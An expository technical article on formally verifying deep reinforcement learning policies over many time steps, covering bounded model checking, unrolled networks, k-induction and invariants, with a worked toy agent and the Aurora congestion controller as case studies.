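# Verifying deep reinforcement learning agents and recurrent networks over many time steps

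## Policies, properties and the multi-step query

Formal verification of a deep reinforcement learning agent tries either to prove mathematically that the agent meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers, or to find a concrete situation in which it fails. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step the program observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward in the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that training adjusts is a neural network. The trained network is the agent's policy, which maps what the agent observes to its next action.

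Engineers have trained such policies to set the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, pick the quality of a video stream, schedule jobs on computer clusters and steer robots. Training often happens in a simulator, where conditions differ from real ones. Testing can reveal that a policy misbehaves, but a proof can cover a continuous range of inputs, which no number of tests can do.

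Unlike a network that labels photographs, a policy changes its own next input through its actions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every single step yet reach an unsafe state after many steps, because errors compound. Most of the tools they compare still check one decision at a time. A common remedy is to copy the network once per time step and have a single-decision verifier check all the copies in one large query.

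### One decision

Most of the policies that researchers have verified are feedforward networks, in which values flow from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the previous layer's values by weights fixed in training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so negative sums become zero. The networks are small by the standards of modern machine learning. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) listed policies for computer systems with between 20 and about 1,500 neurons. They suggested that the networks can be this small because experts choose the inputs by hand, such as a few traffic statistics instead of raw pixels.

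A toy agent shows how the pieces fit together. Its input is one number x between 0 and 10. It picks "high" if x is at least 3 and "low" otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough to build it:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3-x), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The agent picks high exactly when the output y is at least 0. For x = 1 the hidden units hold 0 and 2, so y = −2 and the agent picks low. (The two ReLUs combine to give y = x − 3, so a single weighted sum would do the same job. They are there to give a verifier something to work on.)

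A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The verifier decides whether there is an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. By convention, Q describes the unwanted behavior, so the desired answer is UNSAT, short for unsatisfiable. It means that no such input exists and the requirement holds throughout P. SAT means that one exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. For example, the query with P as 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and Q as y ≥ 0 checks that the toy agent never picks high while x is between 0 and 2. The answer is UNSAT. Widening P to 0 ≤ x ≤ 3.5 changes the answer to SAT, with x = 3.2 as one possible counterexample.

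Many real policies have one output per action and take the action with the highest score. To check a property such as "never choose action 1 on these inputs", a verifier searches for an input among them where output 1 is the highest. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) points out that existing verifiers are less suited to requirements about whichever action the policy selects, because the query cannot fix in advance which output to compare with the rest.

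Most of the experiments used Marabou, a verifier based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over arithmetic constraints has a solution. Everything in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs, and each ReLU is linear too once its phase is known. An active ReLU outputs its input, and an inactive one outputs zero. Fixing every phase leaves a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Marabou's predecessor, introduced by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*, therefore delays choosing phases. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLUs, repairs them one by one, and splits the search into an active and an inactive branch only for a ReLU that needs repeated repair. It also tightens the bounds on each unit during the search, and a unit whose sum cannot be positive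 needs no split. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the phases of all the others. The worst case is still bad, because the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a correct guess of the phases leaves only a linear program to check. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in propositional logic, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve 3SAT fast. Sälzer and Lange (2022) gave this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* after finding flaws in the 2017 proof, and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

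Bounds alone are enough to answer the toy query with x between 0 and 2. The sum x − 3 is at most −1, so h₁ is inactive, and 3 − x is at least 1, so h₂ is active. Therefore y lies between −3 and −1 and cannot reach 0. With x up to 3.5, both sums can have either sign, and the verifier may have to try a phase. In the branch where h₁ is active, it finds inputs such as x = 3.2. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a new default procedure that minimizes the total amount by which a candidate violates the ReLUs. Like the first release, it splits on phases and tightens bounds at every new branch.

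Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded numbers. The difference matters for inputs very close to a boundary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organizers now rerun every counterexample in a fixed reference environment. They let a counterexample overrule another tool's UNSAT result only if it violates the requirement with no numerical tolerance.

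### Runs, and what can go wrong in them

To reason about more than one decision, a verifier needs a description of the environment as well as the policy. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model both as a transition system with a set S of states, a subset I of initial states and a transition relation T. A state is one possible input to the policy. T(x, x′) holds if the action the policy picks on input x can lead to x′ as its next input. A run is a sequence of states that starts in I and follows T at each step.

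The policy is deterministic here, but the environment may not be, so a state can have many successors. Several common training methods instead produce policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and Eliyahu and colleagues left those policies for later work.

For the toy agent, S is the interval [0, 10] and I is [0, 2]. Low takes x to 1 plus or minus 0.5, and high takes it to 6 plus or minus 0.5, with the environment free to choose any value in the range:

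$$T(x,x') \;=\; (x<3 \rightarrow 0.5\le x'\le 1.5)\;\wedge\;(x\ge 3 \rightarrow 5.5\le x'\le 6.5)$$

A state is often a window of recent measurements. Aurora, a learned controller for internet traffic, receives statistics about the last several sending rates it chose. The window determines part of T, because x′ must contain the same measurements as x, shifted by one place, with the oldest removed and a new one added at the end. This reduces the number of successors a verifier has to consider.

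A *safety* property requires that the agent never reaches a bad state, described by a predicate B(x). For the toy agent, B(x) is x ≥ 5. A *liveness* property requires that the agent eventually reaches a good state, described by a predicate G(x). Suppose the toy agent should settle at a low reading, so G(x) is x ≤ 1.5.

For a finite system, standard search algorithms can walk through all the states and look for violations. The state spaces of learned policies are usually infinite, or too large to walk through. Bounded model checking (BMC) looks only at runs of at most k states, where k is the horizon, and expresses the search as one logical formula. The technique dates from 1999 and from hardware and software with discrete states. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, showed that solvers for Boolean formulas could replace binary decision diagrams, a data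 structure whose size tended to explode. Eliyahu and colleagues carried the idea over to neural policies. Their query for a safety violation is

$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k.\;\; I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}B(x_i)$$

The first part requires x₁ to be an initial state, the second requires each later state to be a possible successor of the one before it, and the third requires at least one state in the sequence to be bad. Since k counts states, k = 3 covers two transitions. The bad state can be anywhere in the sequence, so a query at k = 3 also finds violations that appear at k = 1 or 2, as long as every state has a successor.

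The toy agent passes at every horizon because it starts at 2 or below and picks low, which puts it between 0.5 and 1.5, where it picks low again. But BMC cannot show this for all horizons at once. It returns a separate UNSAT for each k, which covers only that horizon. A person can easily see that the interval [0, 2] is an inductive invariant, meaning that runs start inside it and no transition leaves it, but the formula does not express this.

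A liveness violation is a run that goes on forever without reaching a good state, and no finite sequence can display an infinite run directly. A loop can stand in for one:

$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k.\;\; I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\neg G(x_i)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k-1}x_k=x_i$$

No state in the sequence is good, and the last one equals an earlier one. Because T depends only on the current state, the sequence between them can repeat forever if the environment keeps giving the same responses. For the toy agent, the query is UNSAT for all k ≥ 2. A run may start at 2, which is not a good state, but its second state is at most 1.5.

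Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula misses violations that need a longer loop, as well as some that have no loop. A run can avoid the good states forever without returning to the same state, as when a quantity halves at every step, and no choice of k will expose such a run.

Loops also disappear for a duller reason. If the state includes a running counter, two states are never equal, even when the agent is plainly going round in circles. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore introduced *bounded liveness*, which drops the loop and sets a deadline:

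$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k.\;\; I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=l}^{k}\neg G(x_i)$$

The query is satisfiable if there is a run in which no state from position l to position k is good. With l = 1, an UNSAT answer means that every run reaches a good state within its first k states. For the toy agent with l = 1, the answer is SAT at k = 1 (start at 2) and UNSAT at k = 2, so every run reaches a good state within two states. Much of the theory of model checking would class this requirement as a safety property, since a finite run is enough to refute it. Eliyahu and colleagues keep it separate because no single state in the run has to be bad on its own. The bound suits engineering requirements rather well, since an operator whose traffic controller keeps sending too slowly on a clear network needs to know how long this can last, not just that it will eventually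 end.

### One network out of k copies

A neural network verifier takes a network and two conditions, and has no notion of time. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL that translates the BMC formulas into that form. It makes k copies of the policy and places them side by side as one larger network N′, with k times as many inputs and outputs. P requires the first copy's input to be an initial state, and each later copy's input to follow from the previous copy's input and output according to T. Q carries the remaining part of the formula, for instance that at least one state is bad. This copying is known as unrolling. For the toy agent at k = 3, the safety query becomes:

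- **N′:** yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − 3) − ReLU(3 − xᵢ), for i = 1, 2, 3
- **P:** 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, and for i = 1, 2: if yᵢ < 0 then 0.5 ≤ xᵢ₊₁ ≤ 1.5, and if yᵢ ≥ 0 then 5.5 ≤ xᵢ₊₁ ≤ 6.5
- **Q:** x₁ ≥ 5 or x₂ ≥ 5 or x₃ ≥ 5

P now involves outputs and Q involves inputs, unlike in the single-decision query. Marabou accepts such mixed constraints. The third copy of the policy has no effect on this query, because whether x₃ is bad depends only on x₃. It matters when a requirement concerns the action, as in "never slow down when the network is clear". A liveness query also needs the loop constraint. Wu and colleagues describe such a query for a robot that circles forever. It consists of k copies of the policy, the transition constraints between them, and an equation that makes the final state equal to the first.

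A verifier can propagate bounds through the chain of copies as it does through the layers of a single network. Since x₁ is between 0 and 2, y₁ is at most −1, so the first action is low and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1.5. Then y₂ is at most −1.5, so the second action is also low and x₃ is between 0.5 and 1.5. The verifier can therefore answer UNSAT without splitting. When the bounds are less conclusive, the copies can require much more computation, because k copies of a network with n ReLUs raise the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations of phases to 2ᵏⁿ.

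When Eliyahu and colleagues wrote, almost all verifiers accepted only linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not", so users had to approximate any environment with curved dynamics. The first version of the standard query language, VNN-LIB 1.0, also assumed one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge the copies of the network in a multi-step query into a single model file by hand. Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that merging also left the solver with no indication that the copies were identical. The new version lets a query declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, so a solver can reuse the bounds it has derived for one copy when it analyses another. Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version.

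Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and did not enter in 2026, when α,β-CROWN won. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for the whole network on a GPU and splits the problem wherever the bounds are too loose to decide it. Because whiRL treats the verifier as a black box, its BMC formulas can be used with a newer solver if that solver supports their constraints.

Unrolling also allows a kind of split that is not available for a single network call. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that can split the range of an intermediate state as well as the phase of a neuron. Suppose the verifier's bounds on the toy agent's second state, x₂, are 0 and 3.5. Splitting that range at 3 gives one part where the agent picks low and another where it picks high, and the bounds on x₃ become sharp in both.

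### Loose models and spurious counterexamples

T is usually the hardest part to write down. For example, no exact formula describes how the internet responds when one computer changes its sending rate. T is therefore usually an over-approximation, a relation that allows every transition the real system can make and possibly some that it cannot.

An UNSAT answer means that no run of the looser model breaks the requirement. Every run of the real system is also a run of the looser model, so no real run breaks it either. This holds for all three BMC formulas because T never appears under a negation in them, so making T more permissive can only add solutions.

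A SAT answer may be spurious, meaning that the counterexample exists in the model but not in the system. Suppose the toy agent's designer knows little about what low does and models it as leading anywhere in [0, 3.5]. At k = 2 the safety query is still UNSAT, since x₂ is at most 3.5 and the bad states begin at 5. At k = 3 BMC finds a violation, the run 1, 3.2, 6. The agent picks low from 1, and the loose model permits 3.2. The agent then picks high, which leads to 6. The second transition is real, but the first is impossible in the system because low from 1 leads to 1.5 at most. The loose model also produces a spurious liveness violation, already at k = 2. It lets low lead from 2 back to 2, so the loop query finds a run in which the agent never settles.

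The designer therefore needs to check each transition in a counterexample against the system. If one is impossible, the designer can tighten T to exclude it and rerun the query. T can stay approximate. If low led anywhere in [0, 2.9], the model would still be much looser than the system, but every safety query would be UNSAT because the agent would never reach 3, the threshold at which it picks high.

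An error in the other direction is worse because no counterexample reveals it. If low could lead anywhere in [0, 3.5] but the designer had written 1 plus or minus 0.5, the verifier would return UNSAT at every horizon, even though the real agent could still go from 1 to 3.2 to 6.

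## Searching for short violations in Aurora, a learned congestion controller

Aurora, the internet congestion controller with the sliding window of measurements described above, is one of the first real policies that researchers unrolled. Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast a computer sends data over a shared link, usually without knowing the link's capacity or how many other computers are sending. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets of data queue at the link, which increases delays, and the link drops packets once the queue is full. The sender learns about these conditions only from the acknowledgments that the receiver returns for packets that arrive.

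Most senders set their rate using handwritten rules. CUBIC, the default in Linux, cuts the rate whenever a packet is lost. That makes sense on an overloaded link, but some links also lose packets at random, and slowing down does not help with those losses. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train Aurora, a sender that could use its recent measurements to distinguish the two kinds of loss. In their tests, Aurora roughly matched or beat several of the best handwritten rules of the time.

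### Thirty inputs and one output

Aurora divides time into short intervals and keeps its rate fixed within each one. After an interval it computes three statistics from the acknowledgments:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which the delay is rising or falling.
- The latency ratio is the mean delay in the interval divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far. It is never below 1.
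- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 if every packet arrived and 2 if half of them did.

Jay and colleagues chose relative measures like these so that a policy trained on one sort of link would also work on others. The network receives the statistics for the last ten intervals, 30 numbers in all, and returns a single number a. A positive output raises the sending rate r, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it alone:

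$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_{t-1}\,(1+0.025\,a) & \text{if } a\ge 0\\ r_{t-1}\,/\,(1-0.025\,a) & \text{if } a<0\end{cases}$$

An output of −1 divides the rate by 1.025, so 28 such outputs in a row roughly halve it.

Aurora's network has 48 hidden units, which Jay and colleagues arranged in layers of 32 and 16. (Amir and colleagues describe a single layer of 48 in the version they verified.) The original units apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function that Marabou did not support at the time, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The new network earned similar rewards, but two networks with the same average reward can still behave differently on rare inputs. The whiRL results for Aurora therefore apply to the ReLU version and may not hold for the original.

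Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator with one sender. The links carried 100 to 500 packets per second, had delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds and lost up to 5% of packets at random. The reward was 10 times the throughput in packets per second, minus 1,000 times the delay in seconds, minus 2,000 times the fraction of packets lost. Aurora also did well on links more than 20 times faster than any in its training. But they had only test results as evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions, and they wrote that guarantees would be valuable for adoption.

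### From a single repeated state to longer cycles

The first attempt at such guarantees covered very short runs. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, introduced Verily, a tool that used the same BMC formulas for safety and liveness as whiRL later did. They tested it on three systems, including Custard, an earlier congestion controller from Aurora's designers. They wanted to know whether Custard, alone on a link, could get stuck forever at a rate far below the link's capacity.

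Kazak and colleagues searched for a state in which the sending rate has been constant throughout the recorded history, every packet has arrived, the delay has not changed, and the network's output leaves the rate unchanged. If the link has spare capacity, such a state repeats indefinitely. Verily found no such state, taking about a minute per query. It also found none when they let the sending and receiving rates differ slightly.

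This was a liveness query at k = 2, the smallest horizon at which a state can repeat. Since the second state equals the first, the query needs only one call of the network. Eliyahu and colleagues remark that all of Verily's results were at this length and so amounted to ordinary single-decision verification. The query would not have caught a controller that alternates forever between two unhelpful states.

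whiRL, published two years later, removed this restriction by copying the network once per state. For Aurora the transition relation is little more than the sliding window, which shifts by one interval at each step. The network's output determines the sending rate in the new interval, but the rate is not among the 30 inputs. As far as those inputs go, the environment can answer any action with any statistics. This is a very loose over-approximation.

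Every state may also be an initial state. Eliyahu and colleagues explain that a congestion controller has to cope with any starting point, for example after traffic moves to a new route or another sender joins. This choice also simplifies verification, because a run can start in any bad state, so checking k = 1 settles any safety property of Aurora for runs of every length. Only liveness properties need the extra copies.

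The sliding window simplifies the liveness queries too. Let v₁, v₂, … be the statistics of successive intervals, three numbers each. The first state is (v₁, …, v₁₀), the next is (v₂, …, v₁₁), and so on. If the state after p transitions equals the first, then vᵢ₊ₚ = vᵢ for every entry in the window, so the statistics repeat with period p. A cycle of two states must start from a history of the form x, y, x, y, …, x, y, where x and y are each one interval's statistics. It moves to y, x, y, x, …, y, x and then back. A cycle of three states starts from x, y, z, x, y, z, …. Because every state is initial, the queries don't need to include any steps leading up to the cycle.

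For the requirement that Aurora should eventually speed up, the search for a cycle of p states therefore comes down to this:

$$\exists v_1,\dots,v_p.\;\; \bigwedge_{j=1}^{p} N(v_j, v_{j+1},\dots,v_{j+9}) \le 0$$

The indices wrap around after p, and each v must lie in the ranges that the requirement covers. There are p copies of the network but only 3p unknown numbers, whereas p unrelated histories would have 30p.

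In the BMC formula, k includes the repeated state, so k = 2 covers a state that follows itself and k = 3 covers an alternating pair. Eliyahu and colleagues call the alternating pair a cycle of length 2, so the longest cycle considered in each of their results may be one state longer or shorter than it appears.

### Four requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four requirements for Aurora. In all four, the delay stays close to its minimum throughout the history, with all ten latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01 and all ten latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01. The requirements differ in the sending ratio and in how Aurora should respond to it.

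Properties 1 and 2 describe a clear link on which every packet arrives, so all ten sending ratios are exactly 1. Properties 3 and 4 describe a link with a shallow buffer, a queue too short to cause much delay before packets start to drop. In these properties, all ten sending ratios are at least 2, so at least half the packets are lost in every interval.

| Requirement | Type | Outputs in a violation | Result | Time |
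|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. On a clear link, the rate eventually changes | liveness | 0 in every state of a cycle | no violation up to k = 10 | seconds |
| 2. On a clear link, the rate eventually rises | liveness | 0 or negative in every state of a cycle | violation at k = 2 | seconds |
| 3. Under heavy loss, the rate falls at once | safety | 0 or positive in one state | violation at k = 1 | seconds |
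| 4. Under heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | liveness | 0 or positive in every state of a cycle | no violation up to k = 8, no answer at 9 and 10 | seconds to hours |

For property 4, each query took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from k = 4 to 6, and hours at k = 7 and 8. From k = 9, the verifier had not finished after 24 hours, when the experiment stopped. Eliyahu and colleagues ran every query on a single processor thread and noted that parallel solving would be faster.

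The number of copies alone does not explain these times. The query for property 1 at k = 10 took seconds, even though it contains 480 ReLUs and the query for property 4 at k = 8 contains 384. The input ranges are a likely reason. On a clear link, every input is either fixed or confined to an interval no wider than 0.02, so simple bounds probably determine the phase of most ReLUs. Under heavy loss, the sending ratio can take any value from 2 up, which leaves many more phases for the verifier to try.

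### What the counterexamples mean for traffic

In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora lowers its sending rate even though no packets are being lost or queued. It then receives the same excellent statistics and lowers the rate again. Eliyahu and colleagues report that it continues until it reaches the minimum rate and then stays there. Someone downloading a file over this connection would receive data very slowly on an idle link.

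The cycle exists because Aurora's inputs do not include its own rate, so the state stays the same even though the rate changes at every step. Custard's inputs did include past rates, so the same decrease would have produced a different state at each step, with no cycle until the rate reached its minimum.

A counterexample in such a loose model may be spurious. The main transition is realistic, since a sender that slows down on an uncongested link will keep measuring low delay and no loss. The exact numbers are more doubtful, because the transition relation does not connect the latency gradient to the latency ratio, even though a steadily rising delay must eventually change the ratio. With ranges this narrow, ordinary measurement noise could probably produce either value. A SAT answer also shows only that at least one clear-link history leads to the slide, not how many do.

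Property 1 had no violation on the same link, but this gives little assurance because the property only rules out a sending rate that stays constant. A sender that slows down at every step would still satisfy it.

In the counterexample to property 3, Aurora keeps its rate unchanged although recent loss has been high and erratic. At least half of its packets are lost and must be resent. On a shallow buffer, packet loss is the only sign of congestion, because the delay stays low. Histories with this much loss may have been rare in training. The simulator started each sender at 30% to 150% of the link's capacity, and a sender at 150% still gets about two-thirds of its packets through, apart from random losses. It would have had to speed up well beyond its starting rate to lose half of them in ten consecutive intervals.

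Property 4 has the same condition on each state as property 3, but a violation has to last for a whole cycle. Together, the two results suggest that Aurora's failure to slow down is temporary. In every repeating pattern of heavy loss short enough for whiRL to check, Aurora lowers its rate at least once. This guarantee is weak, because a cycle with one small decrease and several large increases would satisfy property 4 while the rate kept rising overall.

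More of the same training seems unlikely to help. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the checks over seven training episodes. Properties 1 and 4 passed after the first episode, and properties 2 and 3 never passed. They guess that the reward penalizes a few outcomes so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid those but never learns some other things. A designer could change the reward, add the counterexamples to the training data, or write a rule that overrides the network in such situations. Eliyahu and colleagues ask readers to take the negative results "with a grain of salt" because the networks they checked were modified versions, some of the systems they studied already have override rules, and a different training run could give different answers.

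The four requirements don't cover how a sender treats others on the same link. In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) trained their own copy of Aurora and ran it in simulation against a CUBIC sender. Their copy got 9.5 times as much throughput as CUBIC. No condition on Aurora's 30 inputs can express fairness directly, because no input measures another sender's traffic. Aurora is now mainly a research baseline. *CCLab* (2026) lists newer learned controllers such as Orca and Sage, and *Canopy* (2024) presents one whose training includes a verifier.

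### What a search up to k leaves open

The result for property 4 covers cycles of about eight states. Aurora makes a decision in every interval, and a training episode in Mbrice and Liu's version lasts 400 intervals. None of whiRL's answers rules out a pattern of losses that repeats every 20 intervals while Aurora never slows down, because a longer cycle does not have to contain a shorter one.

Even with larger horizons, the search would miss violations without a cycle, which Eliyahu and colleagues leave to future work. This matters for Aurora because two states are equal only if all 30 numbers match exactly, and delays measured on a real link hardly ever do. Suppose the latency ratio starts at 1.008 and its distance from 1 halves in every interval, giving 1.004, 1.002 and so on. Every value is within the range for a clear link, and no state ever recurs. If Aurora never raised its rate along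 such a run, it would violate property 2, but a search for cycles could find the failure only through some other run that does repeat.

The narrow input ranges are another limit. None of the four requirements covers a history with one latency ratio of 1.02, and Eliyahu and colleagues admit that they chose the constants in a fairly ad hoc way. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* describes whiRL as limited to "point properties", which hold around inputs picked by hand. That is a little harsh, since the Aurora queries cover regions, though certainly thin ones, and allow a wide range of sending ratios under heavy loss.

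The 2026 paper instead compares two copies of the policy on related inputs across broad ranges. The copies represent alternative inputs at the same moment, whereas whiRL's copies represent successive moments. The paper's version of Aurora has a history of three intervals and layers of 128 units, giving it fewer inputs but a much larger network. One requirement is that the rate should not fall when a larger share of packets gets through and everything else stays the same. Proving this covers a single decision, however the agent arrived at it, but does not rule out a gradual decline in the rate over many steps.

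To prove property 4 for runs of any length, a verifier has to show that Aurora cannot ignore heavy loss for more than some fixed number of steps, whether or not its states repeat. Amir and colleagues did this later in 2021 with k-induction.

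## Proving Aurora's behavior over runs of any length

With k-induction, a verifier can prove a requirement for runs of every length while examining only sequences of bounded length. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied it to Aurora with a new version of whiRL in *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems*, an extended version of their conference paper. The method uses the same unrolled copies of the policy as bounded model checking, but its sequences can start in any state, including states that no run reaches. This makes a proof harder to get, but a successful proof covers every part of every run.

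### A base case and a step

For a safety property with bad states B, k-induction needs two UNSAT answers. One is the base case, which is the BMC query at horizon k: no run has a bad state among its first k states. The other is the step:

$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_{k+1}.\;\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\neg B(x_i)\;\wedge\;B(x_{k+1})$$

A solution to the step query consists of k safe states in a row followed by a bad one.

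If both answers are UNSAT, no run reaches a bad state. Otherwise, some run would have a first bad state. If that state were among the first k, the run's first k states would satisfy the base query. If it came later, the k states just before it would all be safe, and together with the bad state they would satisfy the step query. Both cases contradict an UNSAT answer.

The toy agent, which picks high when x is at least 3 and must keep x below 5, shows why a larger k can help. At k = 1 the step fails because of x = 4, a safe state where the agent picks high and lands on 6. No run reaches 4, but the query doesn't exclude it.

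At k = 2, the state before the bad one must also have a predecessor. The agent can go from a safe state to a bad one only from positions from 3 up to 5. No transition ends there, because every action leads either to 0.5–1.5 or to 5.5–6.5, so the step query is UNSAT. The base case at k = 2 is also UNSAT, so the agent is safe forever.

A SAT answer to the step query does not refute the property, because the sequence may start in a state that no run reaches, as with x = 4. The usual response is to try a larger k.

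### When every k fails

Sometimes no k is large enough. Consider a system whose state is a number x ≥ 0 and whose next state is

$$x' = 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$$

Runs start between 0 and 1, and states at 5 or above are bad. The system is safe because any state up to 4 leads to 0, so every run goes to 0 and stays there.

The trouble comes from a fixed point at x = 40/9, or about 4.444, where x′ equals x. A state slightly above it moves away, and its distance from the fixed point grows tenfold at every step. Starting from 4.5, the system reaches 5 in one step. From 4.45 it goes to 4.5 and then 5, and from 4.445 it goes to 4.45, 4.5 and 5. Adding another 4 before the final 5 always buys one more safe state. In general, the starting point

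$$x_1 = \frac{40}{9} + \frac{5}{9}\cdot 10^{-k}$$

gives exactly k safe states followed by a bad one, so the step query is SAT for every k.

A standard remedy for finite systems is to require all the states in the sequence to be different. A finite system eventually runs out of new states, so the step query of a safe system becomes UNSAT at some k. The remedy doesn't help here, because 4.445, 4.45 and 4.5 are already different and there are infinitely many numbers to choose from.

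An inductive invariant, like the interval [0, 2] for the toy agent, settles the matter at once. Eliyahu and colleagues write the definition of an invariant φ as two conditions:

$$I(x)\Rightarrow\varphi(x), \qquad \varphi(x)\wedge T(x,x')\Rightarrow\varphi(x')$$

If φ also excludes the bad states, no run can reach one. For this system, φ can be "x is at most 4". The initial states satisfy it. From any x up to 4, the next state is 0, which also satisfies it. The bad states begin at 5, so φ excludes them. The verifier needs only one copy of the network, and the ReLU is inactive throughout.

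Ordinary k-induction with k = 1 is the special case where φ is "x is not bad". It fails here because "x is below 5" includes states that no run reaches, such as 4.5. Someone has to come up with the stricter condition, and Amir and colleagues note that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general. Eliyahu and colleagues saw promise in early work on invariants for recurrent networks, but expected agents to be harder because their environments can respond in many ways.

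### Liveness without loops

For liveness, k-induction needs only one query:

$$\exists x_1,\dots,x_k.\;\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\neg G(x_i)$$

If a run violates the property, then from some point on it contains only states that are not good, and any k consecutive states after that point satisfy the query. An UNSAT answer therefore rules out every violation. It also shows that every k consecutive states include at least one good state.

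Because the formula does not require a loop, it covers runs that never return to the same state. One such run, which the cycle search could not find, has Aurora's latency ratio approach 1 by repeatedly halving its distance from 1. But a SAT answer is inconclusive even when the sequence starts in an initial state, because it shows only k states in a row that are not good, and the next one might be good.

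Unreachable states can prevent a proof here too. The toy agent's good states are those at 1.5 or below. From 6 it picks high and can land on 6 again, so k copies of the state 6 satisfy the query for every k, even though no run starting between 0 and 2 reaches 6. Adding the invariant that every state lies between 0 and 2 again solves the problem. The agent then always picks low, so its second state is at most 1.5 and the query is UNSAT at k = 2.

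Aurora does not have this problem, because every state counts as an initial state. For the same reason, its k-induction query is identical to the bounded-liveness query with l = 1, which Eliyahu and colleagues had already defined but had not applied to Aurora.

### whiRL 2.0 and the two proofs

whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. Starting at k = 1, it first runs a BMC query. A SAT answer is a violation, and the tool stops. Otherwise it runs a k-induction query, where an UNSAT answer is a proof. If neither query settles the property, the tool adds 1 to k and repeats, until it reaches a time limit. Amir and colleagues call this a portfolio approach: nobody knows in advance whether the property holds, so the tool looks for a counterexample and a proof side by side.

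Aurora's sliding window keeps the k-induction queries fairly small, because successive states share most of their statistics. For property 4, which requires the rate to fall eventually under heavy loss, the query is

$$\exists v_1,\dots,v_{k+9}.\;\; \bigwedge_{j=1}^{k} N(v_j,v_{j+1},\dots,v_{j+9}) \ge 0$$

where every v has low delay and a sending ratio of at least 2. At k = 5 this involves 14 intervals, or 42 numbers, and five copies of the network with 240 ReLUs in all. The cycle search at the same number of copies has just 15 numbers, so dropping the loop gives the verifier a larger space to search.

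Amir and colleagues report two proofs for infinite runs. Property 2, which requires the rate to rise eventually on a clear link, took a few seconds at k = 2. Property 4 took about 4.5 hours at k = 5 on a desktop computer with six cores. The earlier cycle search had timed out on property 4 at k = 9. The proof at k = 5 makes longer searches unnecessary, because any cycle in which the rate never falls, repeated often enough, would contain five consecutive states without a decrease, which the proof rules out. If the proof is right, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate while heavy loss fills the whole history.

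The 40/9 trap cannot occur with property 2. On a clear link, all the inputs lie in closed and bounded ranges. By a standard compactness argument, if for every k there is a sequence of k states without an increase, there is also an infinite one. So either some k gives a proof, or the model contains an infinite violation. Property 4 puts no upper limit on the sending ratio, so the argument does not apply there.

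The reported proof of property 2 conflicts with the counterexample that Eliyahu and colleagues had found at the same horizon. The invariants whiRL 2.0 produced for Aurora are useful evidence for resolving this conflict.

### Invariants A and B

k-induction can't rescue a safety property that Aurora violates. For such cases Amir and colleagues, in the slides of their October 2021 talk, describe a search for the "2nd best" behavior. The tool starts from a query that is SAT and tightens the bounds on an input or an output until the answer turns to UNSAT.

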